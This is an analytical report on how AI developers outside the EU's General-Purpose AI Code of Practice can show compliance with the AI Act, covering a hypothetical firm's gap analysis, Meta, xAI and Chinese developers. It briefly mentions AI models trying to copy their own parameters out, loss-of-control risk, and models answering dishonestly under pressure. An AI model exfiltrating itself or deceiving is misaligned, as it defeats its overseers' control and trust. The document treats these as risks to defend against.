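In the European Commission's *Model Documentation Form*, a provider enters the number of parameters and the computation and energy used for training, each to at least two significant figures. The provider also describes how it obtained its data and what it did to detect unsuitable material. The form specifies who receives each item. For example, the AI Office can ask for the exact number of parameters, while downstream developers get only a range.

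The EU representative of a company like Northmere must keep a copy for ten years, so deleting old versions sooner would be a mistake, even though Article 53 sets no retention period.

Signatories must also answer downstream developers' requests for further information within 14 days, unless circumstances are exceptional. This requirement would have its own row in a complete analysis because it serves a different duty, under Article 53(1)(b).

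#### Copyright opt-outs

Northmere can't defend this row. In the Copyright chapter published by the European Commission, signatories commit to using crawlers, the programs that collect web pages, that follow robots.txt, a file in which a website's owner lists what crawlers should leave alone. Signatories must also respect other machine-readable opt-outs, such as metadata attached to an image, if a standards body has adopted them, or if they are state-of-the-art, widely used by rightsholders and generally agreed through discussions at EU level.

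Northmere's crawler reads only robots.txt. A photographer whose pictures appear on a newspaper's website doesn't control that site's robots.txt, so metadata may be the photographer's only practical way to opt out. Article 53(1)(c) requires a policy to identify and comply with opt-outs, "including through state-of-the-art technologies". Northmere therefore falls short of the Act as well as the Code.

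The Commission was still consulting on which protocols count in December 2025, according to SCL's *European Commission consults on protocols for reserving rights* (2025). That uncertainty might excuse a company for ignoring an obscure protocol, but not for ignoring every protocol except robots.txt. Northmere therefore has to upgrade the crawler, and until it does, it should record the gap and give a date for closing it.

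#### Outside evaluation

Signatories must have independent outside experts evaluate each systemic risk, in addition to their own tests. They can skip this if the model is similarly safe to, or safer than, one that has already passed a full assessment. They can also skip it if they search early for qualified evaluators, for instance through a public call open for 20 business days, and fail to appoint any. In that case, they must allow for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable.

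Northmere hired outside evaluators for weapons, cyber offence and loss of control. It used its own staff to test for manipulation and never looked for outside evaluators, so neither exception would have applied if it had signed the Code. But Article 55(1)(a) requires state-of-the-art evaluation and adversarial testing without specifying who must do it, and Recital 114 of the Act refers to "internal or independent external testing". Northmere can argue that internal tests fulfil the duty if they are good enough.

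Northmere then has to show that they are, and it can use the Code's standards to do so. The Code's indicators of a qualified team include a relevant doctorate or three years' work in the field. Under the Code, 20 business days is enough time for most evaluations, and testers get access to the version of the model with the fewest safeguards. Northmere documents all of this, sends the AI Office full transcripts of the tests and applies a wider safety margin to the result.

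The Commission might still disagree, but the argument is reasonable. It would be much weaker if Northmere had used no outside evaluators, because nobody independent would have checked any of its methods.

#### Security of the parameters

The Code's cybersecurity commitment requires signatories to name the attackers they intend to keep out. These must include outside groups that already have major infrastructure for cyberattacks but no access to the target company. Such a group is comparable to ten experienced professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on the operation. Signatories must also guard against insiders, including AI models that try to copy themselves out.

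An appendix requires companies to keep a register of every place where they store model parameters, encrypt the parameters with at least 256-bit security, and review who has access at least every six months. Companies must also run background checks on employees and contractors who might get access to unreleased parameters.

Northmere meets all these requirements except the last, because some of its contractors work in a country whose employment law restricts background checks. To compensate, it requires a permanent employee to approve and supervise every session in which these contractors work with the parameters. It also limits outgoing traffic so tightly that copying the whole model would take months. As evidence, it submits access logs and the results of an exercise in which testers posed as dishonest contractors and tried to steal the model.

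The compensating measure limits the damage a hostile person could do with access, whereas a background check is meant to stop them from getting it. Limiting the damage should be enough to meet the Article 55(1)(d) duty to ensure an "adequate level of cybersecurity protection" if the exercise shows that the controls work.

Northmere could have dropped this row if it had released the parameters for anyone to download, since they would no longer need protection from theft. The Code also exempts any model less capable than one whose parameters are already publicly available.

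#### Incident reports

The Code's deadline for a first report depends on the harm. It is two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and 15 for serious harm to health, property or the environment or a breach of fundamental-rights law. The period begins when the company learns that its model was involved or reasonably suspects that it caused the harm. Signatories send an update at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and a final report within 60 days after that. They keep the records for at least five years.

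Northmere's flat seven-day reporting deadline is shorter than the Code's for deaths and harm to health, but longer for disrupted infrastructure and security breaches. The shorter deadlines don't offset the longer ones, because the duty applies to each incident. The Code allows a first report to be incomplete, which makes two days feasible for most companies and makes it harder for Northmere to argue that seven days is not an "undue" delay after its model has helped to shut down a power grid. Northmere loses little by conceding the point, so it adopts the Code's deadlines for disrupted infrastructure and security breaches and keeps its own for the rest.

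#### Keeping the assessment current

Signatories send the AI Office an updated report on their most capable models at least every six months. They can skip the update if nothing about the model has changed, if a more capable one is less than a month away, or if the model is similarly safe to one already assessed. Northmere has no fixed interval but carries out a full assessment before every new version, about five times a year. The Act requires providers to assess and mitigate systemic risks but doesn't set an interval, so Northmere can fairly call its practice equivalent.

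Northmere reassesses its model only when it releases a new version. If researchers found a better way to draw dangerous abilities out of existing models, Northmere might not reassess its model for ten weeks, or for much longer if it stopped releasing new versions. To address this gap, it adds the Code's triggers for outside developments.

### What evidence can carry a row

In its *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025), ALLAI, a Dutch organisation that promotes responsible AI, expects non-signatories to rely on gap analyses, independent evaluations and extensive documentation. Large companies already have much of this material, but they produced it for customers, the public or other regulators, not to prove compliance with Articles 53 and 55.

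#### Technical standards

OpenAI bases the security section of its framework on ISO 27001, an international standard for managing information security, and on SOC 2 Type II evaluations, in which an auditor tests a company's controls over a period of time. These certificates are good evidence for the general items in the Code's security appendix, such as multi-factor authentication and regular software updates. They show little about whether the parameters would withstand an attack by ten professionals, because neither standard specifies an attacker the controls must stop and the company has considerable influence over which systems the audit covers.

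*Securing AI Model Weights*, a report by the American research institute RAND, is a better fit. The Code's drafters cite it as relevant guidance. RAND defines levels of security by the attackers they should withstand, and the attacker in the Code closely resembles the one for RAND's third level. But the report isn't a certifiable standard, so the company still needs someone to test whether it has reached that level.

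#### Outside audits and evaluations

An independent evaluation is strong evidence that a provider has met its duty to evaluate a model. It is weaker evidence that the provider has met its duty to mitigate risk, because the provider may do nothing about the dangers the evaluator finds. The mitigation row of the gap analysis therefore needs a second document showing what the provider changed in response to the evaluation.

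If the company wants to match the Code, its evaluator must also be independent, which the Code defines as having no financial, operational or management dependence on the company and being able to reach conclusions free of its control. A small consultancy that earned most of its income from one developer would struggle to qualify. An evaluator's report also covers only the version of the model that was tested, and developers often update their models within weeks.

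#### A company's own safety framework

Most large developers, including Meta, which signed no part of the Code, have published a framework that describes how they manage severe risks. A framework can fill the column for the company's own measures, but it adds little to the evidence column because it is mainly a plan. The same is true for signatories, so their evidence goes in a separate report on each model. That report contains the results of all relevant evaluations, at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each evaluation, and a detailed justification for why the remaining risk is acceptable. A non-signatory that files only its framework has left out the equivalent of this report.

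#### Filings under California's SB 53

SB 53, a Californian law in force since January 2026, requires large developers of frontier models to publish a safety framework and report certain incidents. OpenAI uses a single framework for both SB 53 and the Code, so the two overlap substantially. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) helps show where the overlap ends. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, wrote it for an imaginary developer and marked which parts derive from the Code or the AI Act, which from SB 53 and which from neither. The framework draws primarily on the Code and secondarily on SB 53, and METR says it may not fully comply with either.

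A filing under SB 53 falls short of the EU duties in several ways. The Californian framework describes how a developer approaches catastrophic risk, whereas Article 55 requires the developer to actually assess and mitigate systemic risk. California counts a risk as catastrophic only if a single incident could cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. The EU definition of systemic risk sets no such threshold and extends to fundamental rights and society as a whole. A model used to manipulate an election could therefore pose a systemic risk under EU law but not a catastrophic risk under Californian law.

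SB 53 generally allows 15 days for an incident report, while the Code allows two days when infrastructure is disrupted. A developer that sent the same report to both regulators on SB 53's last day would therefore miss the Code's deadline by 13 days and have to explain to the AI Office why the delay was not undue.

California's SB 53 doesn't help Northmere, because it covers only models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU threshold. A larger developer could use its Californian filings as evidence in some of the safety rows, but not in the copyright row.

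### The trouble with using the Code as the norm

The main weakness of a gap analysis is that its rows come from the Code, so a company that manages risk in a completely different way will seem to be missing things. Suppose Northmere defined no capability tiers, but estimated the yearly probability that each model would cause serious harm and refused to release any model above a fixed limit. It would have to mark the Code's measure on tiers "absent", and the table would have no row for the method it actually uses. Yet Article 55(1)(b) requires providers to assess and mitigate systemic risks and does not mention tiers. Northmere's method might meet that requirement just as well.

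The Code's numbers have a similar effect. If a table shows the Code's "2 days" beside the company's "7 days", the company looks as if it has failed before anyone has asked whether seven days is too long. But the Act sets no two-day deadline and doesn't require a team of ten attackers. The Code's drafters chose these figures to make vague duties usable, and could have chosen others.

Some commentary on the Code also confuses the Code's standards with the Act's. The Irish law firm William Fry, in *EU Publishes Final Draft of General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, advised that companies which don't sign must prove that they have adequate alternative measures "to meet the same standards". This is correct only if "the same standards" means the Act's. The think tank interface was more careful, saying that providers may draw up their own documentation framework, but that the Code indicates how the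 Commission will probably interpret the Act.

The safety chapter may also not suit every company with a systemic-risk model. Its chairs and vice-chairs wrote in July 2025 that they had drafted it assuming that only about five to 15 providers would be subject to these duties. They warned that the computing threshold might soon cover many models that were no longer among the most advanced. The provider of such a model could argue that some measures are disproportionate to the model's risk. Under the Code, the depth of an assessment should be proportionate to the risk, and smaller firms may file less detailed reports.

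Conversely, a row marked "same" can hide a breach of the Act. The Code's commitment on machine-readable opt-outs covers crawlers that a company runs or has others run on its behalf. A company that bought all its training data ready-made could match that commitment without checking any opt-outs, even though the duty to have a copyright policy applies to it in full. The Code states in its objectives that following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance, so a gap analysis with every row marked "same" isn't conclusive either.

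A company also takes some risk by writing "weaker" in a document for its regulator. The European Commission (2025) promises to keep what it receives confidential, but has not promised to disregard such an entry if it later opens an investigation.

The reasons for doing the comparison anyway are mostly practical. The AI Office's staff know the Code well, so they will read an analysis organised by its measures more quickly than one with its own structure. If a company files no comparison, officials can make their own from whatever information they have, without the company's explanations.

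A company can get most of these benefits without treating the Code as law. It can arrange the table by the articles of the Act. In each row, it can first argue that its measure fulfils the duty, then explain how the measure differs from the Code's. It can also add rows for measures with no counterpart in the Code, such as Northmere's limit on the probability of harm, and leave the Code's column empty there.

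## Meta and the other providers that did not sign, July 2025 to late 2026

Meta is the best-known company that, like the invented Northmere, offers powerful models in the EU and has signed no part of the Code. It announced its refusal on 18 July 2025, eight days after the experts delivered the Code and the same day the Commission published its guidelines.

A day after the Code appeared, Stieffatre reported in *Following publication of code of practice on AI models* that Meta and Google were undecided and that OpenAI was still examining the text. OpenAI soon said it would sign. Google followed at the end of July, but warned that the Act and the Code could slow down AI in Europe. The Commission's first list of signatories, published on 1 August, had 26 companies, according to Kroet (2025) in *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code*. They included Amazon, Microsoft, IBM and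 Mistral. xAI signed only the safety chapter.

The news service MLex reported that the US administration had accused the Commission of forcing American companies to sign the Code of Practice. Meta refused to sign and continued to release models in the EU, which is evidence against that accusation.

### Meta's reasons and the text of the Code

Joel Kaplan, Meta's chief global affairs officer, explained the refusal in a LinkedIn post, citing "legal uncertainties for model developers" and measures "which go far beyond the scope of the AI Act" (Kroet, *Meta rebuffs EU's AI Code of Practice*, 2025). He also warned that European over-reach would hold back frontier AI, but that complaint is about the rules as a whole, which apply to Meta whether or not it signs the Code. Kaplan didn't name any particular measure, so checking his claims means looking for likely examples.

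The measures that most plausibly go beyond the Act are in the Copyright chapter. CCIA Europe, a lobby group that represents Meta among others, said the chapter added measures outside the Act's remit. According to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, CCIA Europe particularly disliked the provisions on opt-outs and on handling complaints from rightsholders. The objection about complaints has some basis, because Article 53 doesn't mention them. The chapter also commits signatories to respect paywalls and to keep their crawlers off known piracy websites. The paywall rule is easier to defend, because EU copyright law already protects paywalls and the Act requires providers to have a policy for complying with that law.

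The safety chapter also goes further than the Act's wording in places, such as in its rule on outside evaluators. Kaplan was therefore right that the Code contains measures the Act doesn't specify, but "far beyond" is an exaggeration, since most of these measures are one way of carrying out a duty that Meta has anyway.

His complaint about legal uncertainty is also partly right. Signatories get no presumption of conformity, and the European Commission's text of the Copyright chapter states that following the Code "does not constitute compliance" with copyright law. A signatory could carry out every measure and still lose a lawsuit from a publisher. But Meta faces the same lawsuits outside the Code, where it also has to meet the undefined test of adequacy. The uncertainty is a good reason not to expect too much from signing, but it gives little reason to think a company is safer if it doesn't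 sign.

CCIA Europe made the more practical objection that signatories would be at a disadvantage compared with non-signatories. That would be true if the AI Office asked less of companies outside the Code, but the Commission's position was that it would not. It described the Code as the benchmark for showing compliance, according to MLex's *Meta won't sign EU AI Act code of practice* (2025), and warned that companies outside might face more scrutiny. Safety incidents have also drawn scrutiny. In November 2026, the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic, both signatories, for more information about such incidents, as Uuk reported in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (2026).

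A week before Meta refused to sign the Code, members of the European Parliament criticised it as too weak. A group that included the Italian member Brando Benifei and the German member Axel Voss complained that the Commission had allowed late cuts to public transparency and weaker rules on risk assessment. Voss wrote that the Code narrowed the Act and created legal uncertainty. Benifei, who helped to negotiate the Act, told IAPP that providers had won important concessions, "so there's no excuse not to uphold the Code".

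Kaplan and Voss made the same complaint for opposite reasons, and both could be right about different measures. Voss's complaint is more worrying for a company outside the Code. If the Code falls short of the Act on risk assessment, the company can't be sure that matching the Code there is enough, even though the Commission and the AI Board found the Code adequate.

### The shrinking list of signatories

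The European Commission's list had grown to 28 full signatories by 17 April 2026. By 1 August it had fallen to 21, and it was unchanged on 9 September. All three versions list xAI in a note below the full signatories.

Eight names disappeared: Accexible, AI Alignment Solutions, Cyber Institute, Euc Inovação Portugal, Humane Technology, Lawise, re-inventa and Virtuo Turing. One new name, AI Studio Delta, appeared. The Commission gave no reason on the page, and the companies do not appear to have explained publicly.

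They may have withdrawn, which the Commission allows at any time. The change came in the last months before the enforcement powers began, when a small company might well have reconsidered a promise made a year earlier. But the Commission lists only signatories that agree to be listed, so a company could have left the list but remained a signatory. The Commission may also have removed companies that turned out not to provide a general-purpose model.

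A little evidence supports this last explanation. The AI Accountability Lab at Trinity College Dublin tracks the training-data summaries that providers have to publish, and its *GPAI Training Transparency* includes no model from any of the eight. But it includes none from Dweve or Open Hippo either, and both are still on the Commission's list.

Whatever the reason for the drop from 28 to 21, the large developers did not leave. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI were on the list in both April and September.

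### Which duties apply to Meta's models

Meta's Llama 4 models came out in April 2025, so the later deadline of August 2027 applies to them. Anyone can download Llama 4, but its terms require the largest companies to request a separate licence from Meta, so it does not qualify for the open-source exemption.

The later Muse models have no such grace period. The table lists the main ones.

| Model | Release | Parameters | Duties | Open-source exemption |
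|---|---|---|---|---|
| Muse Spark | April 2026 | Closed | Article 53; Article 55 if it has systemic risk | No |
| Muse Image | July 2026 | Closed | Article 53; Article 55 if it has systemic risk | No |
| Muse Glimmer | August 2026 | Published | Copyright policy and training-data summary | Probably |
| Muse Wonder | October 2026 | Closed | Article 53 and very probably Article 55, if offered in the EU | No |
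| Muse Spark Open | October 2026 | Published | Depend on the licence and on systemic risk | Possibly |

#### Muse Spark

A team led by Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, built Muse Spark over nine months, according to Axios' *Meta debuts Muse Spark, first AI model under Alexandr Wang* (2026). Meta put the model on the EU market on 8 April 2026, the day it launched. The provider is Meta's subsidiary Meta Platforms Ireland, so Meta doesn't need to appoint an EU representative. The duties in Article 53 apply in full because Meta kept the model's parameters secret.

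It is harder to say whether Muse Spark has systemic risk. Kahn (2026) reported in Fortune that Meta claims it can match its older model Llama 4 Maverick with less than a tenth of the computation, but we can't infer from this how much computation Meta used to reach Muse Spark's new level of ability.

Meta has published one relevant figure. In Meta's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026), the company reports more than 10 trillion tokens (fragments of words, or their equivalent in other media) for text, the same for images and video, and the same again for audio. That makes at least 30 trillion. A common rule of thumb is that training takes six operations per parameter per token. If Meta trained on all this material once, the model would reach the Act's threshold at about 56 billion parameters:

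6 × (5.6 × 10¹⁰ parameters) × (3 × 10¹³ tokens) ≈ 10²⁵ operations

Many recent models have far more parameters than that but use only some of them for each token, and only the ones used count in the formula. On this evidence, Muse Spark could be on either side of the threshold.

The Commission can also designate a model because of its capabilities. In its report on Muse Spark 1.1, a July 2026 update, Meta (2026) concluded that the model reached Meta's "high risk" threshold before safeguards, though not for loss of control. With safeguards, Meta rated the remaining risk "moderate or lower" in every area. The rating with safeguards wouldn't help Meta argue that the model poses no systemic risk, because the Commission disregards safeguards on that question.

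If the model has systemic risk, Meta had to notify the Commission and must meet all four duties in Article 55. Notifications go through a confidential channel, so outsiders can't check whether Meta sent one.

#### Glimmer, Spark Open and Wonder

Muse Glimmer is the clearest case for the open-source exemption. Hugging Face's *Meta is back with Muse Glimmer* (2026) describes it as a 30-billion-parameter model that Meta released under Apache 2.0, a standard open-source licence. By the same rule of thumb, Meta would have had to train it on about 56 trillion tokens, a great deal for a model of this size, to reach the threshold for systemic risk. As long as Meta also publishes the architecture and information on use, it probably has to provide only the copyright policy and the training-data summary.

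In September 2026 Meta released Muse Spark 1.3 without deciding whether to publish its parameters. It still planned to publish those of version 1.2, according to *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026). On 12 October it released Muse Wonder, its most capable model so far, but did not publish the parameters. On 15 October it released Muse Spark Open, a weaker model for coding and for agents, which carry out tasks on their own. Anyone could download its parameters.

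Wang said that Meta "will generally not open-source our most powerful models", for safety and capability reasons. In *Meta opens a weaker AI model while keeping the frontier closed* (2026), Constantin argued that the Act's exemption is based on this split between open and closed models. That is only roughly true, because the exemption doesn't cover models with systemic risk, and a model weaker than Muse Wonder can still have it. If Muse Spark Open doesn't have systemic risk, its licence still has to pass the Commission's strict test to qualify.

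Publishing Muse Wonder would probably not have changed Meta's obligations under the Act, although Constantin had written three days earlier, in *Meta says its new Muse model has reached the AI frontier* (2026), that publication would decide them. Meta says the model matches ChatGPT and Claude on coding and on financial and legal work. A model that good almost certainly has systemic risk, so the exemption would not apply. Meta initially offered Muse Wonder to developers through a programming interface and a coding tool, which is enough to place a model on the EU market if customers there can use them.

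### What Meta has published

Meta doesn't have to publish most of what it would use to prove compliance, so its public documents show only part of the case it could make.

#### The safety framework and model reports

The main document is Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, whose second version dates from April 2026. It covers catastrophic risks in three areas: chemical and biological weapons, cybersecurity and loss of control. For each, Meta describes outcomes it wants to prevent and how a model could contribute to them. It tests the model without safeguards, assigns a risk level, adds safeguards and assesses the remaining risk. The chief AI officer or the director of alignment and risk then decides whether to release the model.

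Meta promises to publish a "preparedness report" with each frontier release. The report is to cover the test results, how hard the testers tried to bring out the model's abilities, the access Meta gave to outside evaluators, the safeguards and the reasons for release. This is close to what the Code requires in a model report. Meta also promises to update a report promptly if something changes its assessment, such as a major incident.

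Meta has published at least three Safety & Preparedness Reports. The *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report* found the remaining risk acceptable for use in the Meta AI assistant. The *Muse Spark Contemplating Safety & Preparedness Report* covers a version in which several agents work on a problem together, and found that risk levels stayed the same. The third report covers Muse Spark 1.1. The reports would be good material for the evaluation and mitigation rows of a gap analysis.

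The framework has some gaps compared with the Code. Its three areas leave out harmful manipulation, nuclear weapons and radiological weapons, though Meta says it is investigating further risks. Meta promises to involve outside experts only "where appropriate". It says it will report critical incidents "as appropriate" but doesn't commit to a deadline.

The Code doesn't bind Meta on any of these points, but Meta needs an argument under Article 55 for each. Its position on manipulation is probably the hardest to defend. The Act's definition of systemic risk extends to society as a whole, so Meta would have to show either that its models pose no such risk or that it manages the risk under some other policy. The missing deadline is easier to fix, since Meta could set one internally and show it to the AI Office.

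#### The training-data summary and copyright

Meta has published training-data summaries for Muse Spark, Muse Image and Muse Glimmer. In July 2026 Maynard, who compiles these summaries on a personal blog, found that Meta had used the Commission's template for Muse Spark, but that two signatories, Anthropic and Mistral, had not used it for their models.

Meta gave little detail in the template. In the field for large public datasets, it described its sources in general terms. For the questions about crawler names and the most important websites, it linked to a page for developers. It identified the models that produced its synthetic data only as "a collection of generative AI models".

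Meta says it collected data up to June 2026, two months after it put Muse Spark on the market, so the summary must also cover a later version, probably Muse Spark 1.1. Meta names only "Muse Spark", and a rightsholder can't tell which material went into which version.

In *Muse Spark* (2026), the AI Accountability Lab gave Meta's summary a C for transparency and a D+ for usefulness, the same grades it gave several of Anthropic's summaries. Meta's answers are therefore typical of the industry, but that does not make them "sufficiently detailed" under the Act.

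The most important answer in the template for a non-signatory is the one on opt-outs. Providers state whether they have signed a code with commitments on opt-outs, then describe the measures they take. Meta answered "No" and, for the measures, referred again to its page about crawlers. Elsewhere in the summary, it says only that its crawlers are "designed to respect standard web protocols". It doesn't name the protocols or explain what it does about opt-outs in data it gets from others.

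Meta doesn't have to publish a copyright policy, so it may still have a complete one. Rightsholders can see what a signatory has promised by reading the Copyright chapter, but Meta's summary gives them no comparable account.

### DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot

The Commission's September 2026 list includes no Chinese developers. DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot have all released models for anyone to download, which normally places those models on the EU market. Alibaba wants European users. According to Constantin, its chairman said in Turin in October 2026 that open source was Europe's only route to independence.

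Many of these models could benefit from the open-source exemption, but the strongest may not. In August 2026, AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* cited reports that Moonshot's Kimi K3 was comparable to the larger American models. If Kimi K3 has systemic risk, Moonshot has the same duties as OpenAI and must also have a representative in the EU.

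It is not publicly known whether any of the three has appointed a representative under the AI Act. Discussion of DeepSeek's representative has concerned the one required by EU data protection law. *DeepSeek One Year Later* (2026) describes that requirement as an important enforcement tool for data protection authorities. A representative under the AI Act should help the AI Office in the same way, by giving officials someone within the EU to deal with. The paper also found that DeepSeek had been slower to accommodate regulators in Europe than elsewhere, and that Italy's ban on its service was still in force after a year. The ban has no bearing on whether DeepSeek complies with the AI Act.

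The training-data summaries are better evidence. By 7 August 2026, days after the enforcement powers began, the AI Accountability Lab had found a summary from only one Chinese provider, MiniMax. The Lab named DeepSeek, Alibaba, Baidu, Tencent, Xiaomi and Huawei among the companies that had recently released models. By 2 December it had also found summaries from DeepSeek, Tencent and ByteDance. The start of enforcement may have prompted these, but the Lab stresses that such documents are hard to find, so some may have existed earlier.

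The summary for DeepSeek-V4 was a real change for DeepSeek. In December 2025 Stanford CRFM's *DeepSeek Transparency Report* had given the company no points for disclosing how it acquired its data, noting only statements such as that it had trained an earlier model on web pages and e-books. The Lab still graded the new summary only D+ on both of its measures. But DeepSeek had no obvious reason to fill in an EU template unless it accepted that the Act applied to the model.

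The Lab listed the summaries it had found by December and those it considered missing. Neither list includes Alibaba, Moonshot, Muse Wonder or Muse Spark Open. The lists are incomplete, so absence from both is not evidence of whether a company has met its duty.

### Other providers outside the Code

NVIDIA, Adobe, Midjourney and Thinking Machines aren't on the Commission's list either, but the Lab has found training-data summaries from all four. Adobe's summary received a C+ for transparency and a B+ for usefulness, while Midjourney's received a D and a D+. The Swiss AI Initiative, a public research project that hasn't signed the Code, received an A and an A+ for its Apertus model, higher grades than any large commercial signatory.

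The Lab also listed 46 models for which it considered a summary mandatory but couldn't find one. All 46 come from companies that have signed the Code, including Google, Anthropic and OpenAI. The Lab seems to have looked less thoroughly for missing summaries from non-signatories, so the list doesn't prove that non-signatories are more reliable. But the Code has no measure on the training-data summary, so there was little reason to expect signatories to do better.

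## Signing only some chapters: xAI's choice and its legal effect

xAI is the only company that the Commission lists as having signed part of the Code. According to The Star's *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security* (2025), published two days before the duties began, the company said it supports AI safety and would sign the Safety and Security chapter. It called other parts of the Act and the Code "profoundly detrimental to innovation" and described the copyright provisions as over-reach.

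xAI named no particular measure, and it complained about the Act and the Code together, although only the Code is optional. Its objection to the Transparency chapter is hard to reconstruct, because that chapter mostly asks for information that Article 53 requires anyway. Its additions are fairly modest, such as the 14-day limit for answering downstream developers.

The European Parliamentary Research Service (2025) counted 40 measures in the final Code, five of them on copyright. Three more are in the Transparency chapter, so xAI accepted 32 measures and refused eight.

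The European Commission says in a note below its list of signatories that xAI "will have to demonstrate compliance" with the transparency and copyright obligations "via alternative adequate means". xAI is in the same position as Meta on those two subjects.

### What an opt-out costs

Under paragraph 94 of the European Commission's guidelines, a provider that opts out of a chapter loses "the benefits of facilitating the demonstration of compliance in that respect". The words "in that respect" limit the loss to the duties that the chapter covers.

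For xAI, the rule works out as follows.

| Duty | Can xAI rely on the Code? | What xAI must show instead | Treatment under the guidelines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation, Article 53(1)(a) | No | Its own documentation, with every item the Act lists | Possibly more requests for information |
| Information for downstream developers, Article 53(1)(b) | No | Its own documents for those developers | Possibly more requests for information |
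| Copyright policy, Article 53(1)(c) | No | A policy that detects and respects opt-outs | Possibly more requests for information |
| Training-data summary, Article 53(1)(d) | No, because the Code doesn't cover it | A summary on the Commission's template | Same as for full signatories |
| Safety and security, Article 55(1) | Yes | Nothing else, if it follows the chapter | Enforcement focused on adherence; increased trust; possible reduction of a fine |

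Paragraph 95, which calls for a compliance report from providers outside the code, fits xAI less well. It refers to providers that "do not adhere" to a code, as if a company either followed all of it or none. Read literally, it might require xAI to report on everything or on nothing. The sensible reading is that xAI must report on how it meets its Article 53 duties, while its safety framework and model reports cover Article 55.

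The Act mentions partial adherence only once, and for the opposite case. Article 56(7) lets providers without systemic-risk models limit their adherence to the Article 53 duties. The provision covers whom the AI Office may invite to join and does not forbid other arrangements, though a lawyer could infer from it that the legislators expected developers of the most capable models to accept the whole code. The Commission has also accepted xAI's partial signature in its public list.

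### Where the chapters overlap

The Safety and Security chapter has its own documentation requirements, so xAI can follow it without filling in the Transparency chapter's standard form, but it must still record much of the same information. Under that safety chapter, each model report must describe the model's architecture and how xAI trained it, including the data. Measure 10.1 requires a more detailed description of the architecture, evaluations and safeguards, which the AI Office can ask to see.

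xAI can reuse this material in the technical documentation it owes under Article 53(1)(a). It then has to add items such as energy consumption, and write the separate documents for downstream developers. Opting out of the Transparency chapter therefore saved it little work.

The overlap could cause problems if the two sets of documents are inconsistent. For example, xAI might state in a model report that it made a model safer by filtering instructions for growing pathogens out of the training data. The AI Office could compare that claim with the technical documentation's description of the data. If the description is too vague to confirm the claim, the safety case is weaker, even though xAI signed the safety chapter.

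Doubt about whether xAI meets the duties in the chapters it did not sign could affect how officials read its evidence under the chapter it did sign, though not automatically. The guidelines give no reason to distrust xAI's safety measures merely because it refused the Copyright chapter. But they link the "increased trust" in signatories to openness, and an official who has struggled to get a copyright policy out of a company may read its model reports more sceptically.

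A partial signature can also count towards a lower fine. Under Article 101(1), the Commission must consider commitments made in "relevant" codes, and the article does not require the company to have signed every chapter. If xAI breached a safety duty despite carrying out the safety chapter's measures, it could ask for a reduction. If it breached the copyright duty, it would have no copyright commitment to cite. It could cite its safety work as a sign of general good faith, but that argument is weak because the safety measures do not protect rightsholders.

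### Signing the safety chapter without having to

A provider with no systemic-risk model can voluntarily sign the safety chapter. The European Commission expects the provider to specify which of its models the chapter will cover.

Article 55 does not apply to those models, so the signature does not help the company prove compliance. If the company later abandoned the measures, it would break its commitment but not the Act. It might still sign to reassure customers, or to practise before it trains a model above the threshold. The Commission's list gives only names, so readers can't tell whether a smaller signatory such as Fastweb or Pleias signed two chapters or three.

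If a company that signed only the first two chapters later develops a model with systemic risk, it becomes a partial signatory even though its signature hasn't changed, and it has to prove compliance with Article 55 by alternative means. This arguably leaves it worse off than xAI, because the safety duties are the vaguest in the Act's chapter on general-purpose models. The company can avoid this by signing the safety chapter in time.

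### A sound use of a voluntary tool, or the cheaper duties?

xAI's choice is easy to defend in law, since the Act lets providers choose how to prove compliance. xAI also accepted by far the longest chapter, which deals with the most severe risks. If the Commission had insisted on all three chapters or none, xAI might well have signed none, and the AI Office would then have lost its promise of regular safety reports.

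The number of measures in a chapter is a poor guide to how burdensome it is. Most large developers already had some kind of safety framework in 2025, so signing the safety chapter partly meant extending existing work. Signing the Copyright chapter could reduce the training data available to a developer, because signatories promise to respect opt-outs and keep their crawlers away from piracy websites. They also make promises to outsiders, who can complain if the company breaks them, whereas most safety documents go confidentially to the AI Office.

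Signing only some chapters also has a political benefit. Tech Policy Press' *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice* argues that some in the EU treated large companies' signatures as the measure of the Code's success, which let companies exploit the possibility of not signing. A partial signature lets a company keep some of that leverage and still announce its support for AI safety.

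Opting out of the Code's copyright chapter leaves xAI's legal duty on copyright unchanged. Whether it reduces xAI's work in practice depends on what the AI Office asks for. If officials demand a full account of xAI's copyright policy and test it, xAI may end up doing as much work as a signatory, with less certainty about the result. If they never ask, xAI will have avoided the Code's copyright measures with almost no downside.

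### xAI's record on the signed chapter

xAI published a risk management framework on 20 August 2025, about three weeks after it announced that it would sign. The framework deals with malicious use and loss of control, and sets numerical limits for releasing a model. For example, a model must give dishonest answers in fewer than half the cases on MASK, a test of whether models contradict their own beliefs under pressure. The Code asks for measurable criteria like this one, but xAI would have to justify why a model that lies 49% of the time poses an acceptable risk. It dated a later document, its *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework*, 31 December 2025, the day before California's SB 53 took effect.

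On the same day in August 2025, xAI published a model card for Grok 4, a report on the model's safety tests. It had released the model six weeks earlier, before signing the Code. For new models, the safety chapter requires a report by the time of release, with an extension of up to 15 business days in some cases, so a six-week delay would now break xAI's commitment.

The public evidence is limited because the full framework and the model reports go to the AI Office. Signatories have to publish summaries only as far as needed to assess or mitigate systemic risk. It is therefore mainly the AI Office that can judge whether xAI has complied with the chapter.

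### Its record on the other two

On the Article 53 duties, the main public evidence is the training-data summary, and it shows a change in xAI's conduct.

Before July 2026, Maynard counted xAI among the developers that had not used the Commission's summary template. He attributed this to the later deadline for models released before 2 August 2025. That deadline explains why there was no summary for Grok 4, or for any later version that xAI built from it. It doesn't obviously explain why there was none for Grok Code Fast 1, a coding model that xAI released in late August 2025 and said it had built from scratch. If xAI offered that model in the EU, it probably owed a summary from the start.

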